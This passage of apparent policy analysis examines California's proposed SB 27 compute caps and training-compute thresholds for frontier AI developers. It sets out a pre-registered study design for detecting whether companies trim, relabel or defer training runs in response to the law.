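SB 27 would apply to companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier R&D in the past year and have trained at least one model using more than 10^25 operations. Its sponsor expects it to cover five companies (Focal News, *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI*, 2026). Each would publish a monthly report showing how it divides its compute among reducing risks, R&D and serving customers (Data Governance Signal, *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*).

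These reports would fill much of the gap in existing disclosures, but they would have weaknesses. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that the R&D category would combine final training runs with experiments, that independent verification would start only in October 2028, eighteen months after the bill's main limits, and that each developer could choose the way of counting operations that made its R&D share look smallest. They make these criticisms even though they want the bill to pass and have advised one of its sponsors.

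SB 27 would also change the spending that researchers wanted to measure. From April 2027, it would cap the share of compute that a covered company could use for frontier R&D. Suppose the cap is 60% and a company uses 70 of its 100 units of compute for R&D. It could cut R&D to 60 units, or keep all 70 and buy 17 more units to serve customers. In the second case, total spending on compute rises but the R&D share falls, so a researcher who looked only at the share would wrongly conclude that the company had cut back.

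The bill would also make covered companies wait before using a new model to automate their own research, but only if the model was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Lifland and colleagues worry that companies would use smaller models for this research instead. A company might then train an extra model with 9 × 10^24 operations for internal use and leave its flagship unchanged. Models would cluster just below the threshold even though companies had spent more and had not scaled back any training run.

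A spending trigger imposes duties when investment itself crosses a threshold. If SB 27's duties are expensive, a company about to spend $1.05 billion on frontier R&D has a reason to stop at $999 million. But according to Lifland and colleagues, the trigger counts only R&D on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so the company could also move some projects to smaller models. Researchers would need its total R&D budget to tell whether it had cut spending or only shifted it.

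State officials would review the cap and the waiting period every three months. Frequent changes could help researchers, but officials would probably tighten the limits when AI was advancing fastest, which would bring back the original confounding. A lottery to assign companies different start dates would avoid this. But with only five companies, there are ten ways to choose which two go first, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance one time in ten. A lottery would work better among developers near 10^25, who are more numerous, if legislators accepted treating similar companies differently for a few months.

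### The study plan

Researchers should publish their plan before the legislature votes. The plan should fix the main outcomes, the bins around each threshold, the comparison groups and the follow-up period, so that nobody can choose them after seeing the results. The two main outcomes would be the number of models just below and just above each threshold, and total spending on research compute. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that California's session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, which leaves little time.

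A regulator or auditor would hold the compute totals, since developers are unlikely to publish them all. For each model, the record should give the number of operations to at least two significant figures, the chip-hours, and a separate total for each training stage. AB 1's evaluators could collect these figures at large developers, but the study would need another auditor for smaller ones. Anthropic's framework would forbid evaluators from disclosing a model's size or cost. To comply, researchers could write the analysis code in advance, and the auditor could run it and release only combined results. Each group should have at least five developers, because with only two, either could work out the other's figure from the average.

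The record also needs to include planned training runs. A developer would log the intended size of a run when it reserved chips, then log every revision or cancellation with a date and a reason. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. That change would give California a reason to keep records of models that are never released to the public.

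Comparing completed runs with their plans makes the test more powerful because researchers no longer have to guess how many models would otherwise have been just above a threshold. Suppose completed runs normally differ from their plans by about 15%. Near 10^25, if compliance adds 5% to the cost of a run, the earlier model of developers' choices predicts an average cut of 18% among the runs they trim. With five such runs, the average gap between planned and actual compute would be 2.7 times its standard error. Near 10^26, with three runs cut by an average of 10%, the gap would be barely larger than its standard error, so the test is again more likely to detect an effect at the lower threshold.

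Anthropic made its 10^25 proposal public in June 2026. Plans from before then are the best baseline for an American threshold at that level, and researchers should use them to group developers by their largest planned run:

| Largest run planned before June 2026 | What a move from 10^26 to 10^25 changes | What trimming predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 × 10^24 | Nothing yet | No change |
| 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 | A new threshold nearby | Runs planned just above 10^25 shrink |
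| 2 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^25 | New duties, but too far above the threshold to avoid them cheaply | No change in size |
| 8 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26 | Less reason to stay below 10^26 | Runs that developers had trimmed grow back |
| Above 1.5 × 10^26 | Tougher duties only | No change in size |

If the thresholds affect investment, the legal change should shrink training runs near 10^25 and enlarge those near 10^26. A chip shortage should shrink runs in both groups, and cheaper chips should enlarge them. It's hard to think of anything except the legal change that would move the two groups in these opposite directions in the same months.

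This also means that lowering a threshold could raise total spending even if thresholds discourage investment. At October's prices, a developer that restored a run from 10^26 to 1.2 × 10^26 would spend about $38 million more, while one that trimmed a run from 1.2 × 10^25 to 10^25 would spend $3.8 million less. Ten such cuts would offset one such increase, so the study must report the two groups separately.

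Researchers would run the same tests at placebo thresholds fixed in advance, such as 10^24, 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26, and on a date when no rule changed. If the models near 3 × 10^25 shifted as much as those near the legal thresholds, the law probably would not explain either shift.

### What each explanation predicts

"Falls" and "rises" in this table mean relative to comparable developers that the change doesn't affect, since almost everyone's spending will grow.

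| Hypothesis | Model totals near each threshold | Total research compute | Spending by smaller developers | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | No more change at 10^25 and 10^26 than at placebo thresholds | Unchanged | Unchanged | No break around the legal dates |
| Trimming | A pile-up leaves 10^26 and forms just below 10^25, with a gap above it | Falls near 10^25 if developers give up the spare chips (evidence that the rule moves investment); otherwise unchanged | Falls, if at all, among those planning runs just above 10^25 | Plans shrink once the new threshold looks likely |
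| Relabelling | Reported totals move below 10^25, but chip-hours don't fall | Unchanged | Unchanged | Counting methods or training stages change near the start date |
| General deterrence | Fewer or smaller runs well above 10^25, without a pile-up | Falls across newly covered developers | Falls, even at companies that expect coverage only later | Chip orders fall before training runs do |
| Advantage to large firms | Small developers train fewer models above 10^25; large ones train as many or more | Falls at small developers and rises at large ones; the total could go either way | Falls | The gap widens over several years |

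The strongest evidence that the rule itself changes investment would be training runs that stop clustering just below the old threshold and start clustering just below the new one, together with lower total spending by the developers that shrank their runs. Clustering alone isn't enough, because those developers might have counted their compute differently, used the spare chips for experiments, or trained extra small models to escape SB 27's waiting period.

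Lower spending without a pile-up would be harder to interpret. The duties could have deterred developers of every size, but a funding shortage at mid-sized companies would produce much the same pattern. The evidence for deterrence would be stronger if spending fell only among newly covered developers, and if their chip orders fell soon after the bill became likely to pass. Researchers would also need to check spending by uncovered rivals, which might be renting the chips that covered companies gave up.

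Annual budgets are too coarse to show how a developer used the money it saved by shrinking a training run. The $3.8 million saved in the example is 2.7% of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on R&D compute in a year. The auditor should instead track the chip-hours freed by each change of plan. If the developer used them for experiments, its research investment didn't fall. If it used them to serve customers, research investment fell but spending on chips didn't. Research investment and chip spending both fell only if the developer ended a lease or cancelled an order.

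### Internal documents

Budget papers and revised training plans could directly show the reason for a change. The most useful evidence would be a dated proposal for a run of 1.3 × 10^25 operations and a later one that reduced the run to 9.8 × 10^24, cited the new law as the reason and changed nothing else. A few such cases could be more convincing than a small statistical excess, though they wouldn't show how common the behaviour was.

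SB 53 was designed to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy, as Singer, Bateman and colleagues explain in *Trust but Verify* (2026). California could also collect training plans to learn about the law's costs. Lawsuits might uncover documents too. The state's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, and records from that case could include the size of the models involved. But the habits of a company that got into trouble may not be typical.

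Developers have reasons to tailor their plans if they know a regulator will read them. A company opposed to a law could propose an unrealistically large run, cut it to the size it always wanted and blame the threshold. A company worried about looking evasive could give a technical reason for a cut it made to avoid the law. Large companies also write more down than start-ups, so a search of documents could miss start-ups that abandoned an idea after a short conversation. Interviews have similar problems, and American banks reported higher regulatory costs than their behaviour implied.

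Plans from before June 2026 are less open to this kind of manipulation. For later plans, the auditor could ask each developer to submit a sealed forecast of its next run under both the old threshold and the new one, before the developer knew which would apply. Contracts are better evidence than forecasts or memos, because a company that reserves chips for a large run has to pay for them or find someone else who will. If a company reserved enough chips for 1.3 × 10^25 operations, then paid a fee to cancel a quarter of the reservation the week after AB 1 passed, it would be hard to argue that the larger run had never been a serious plan.
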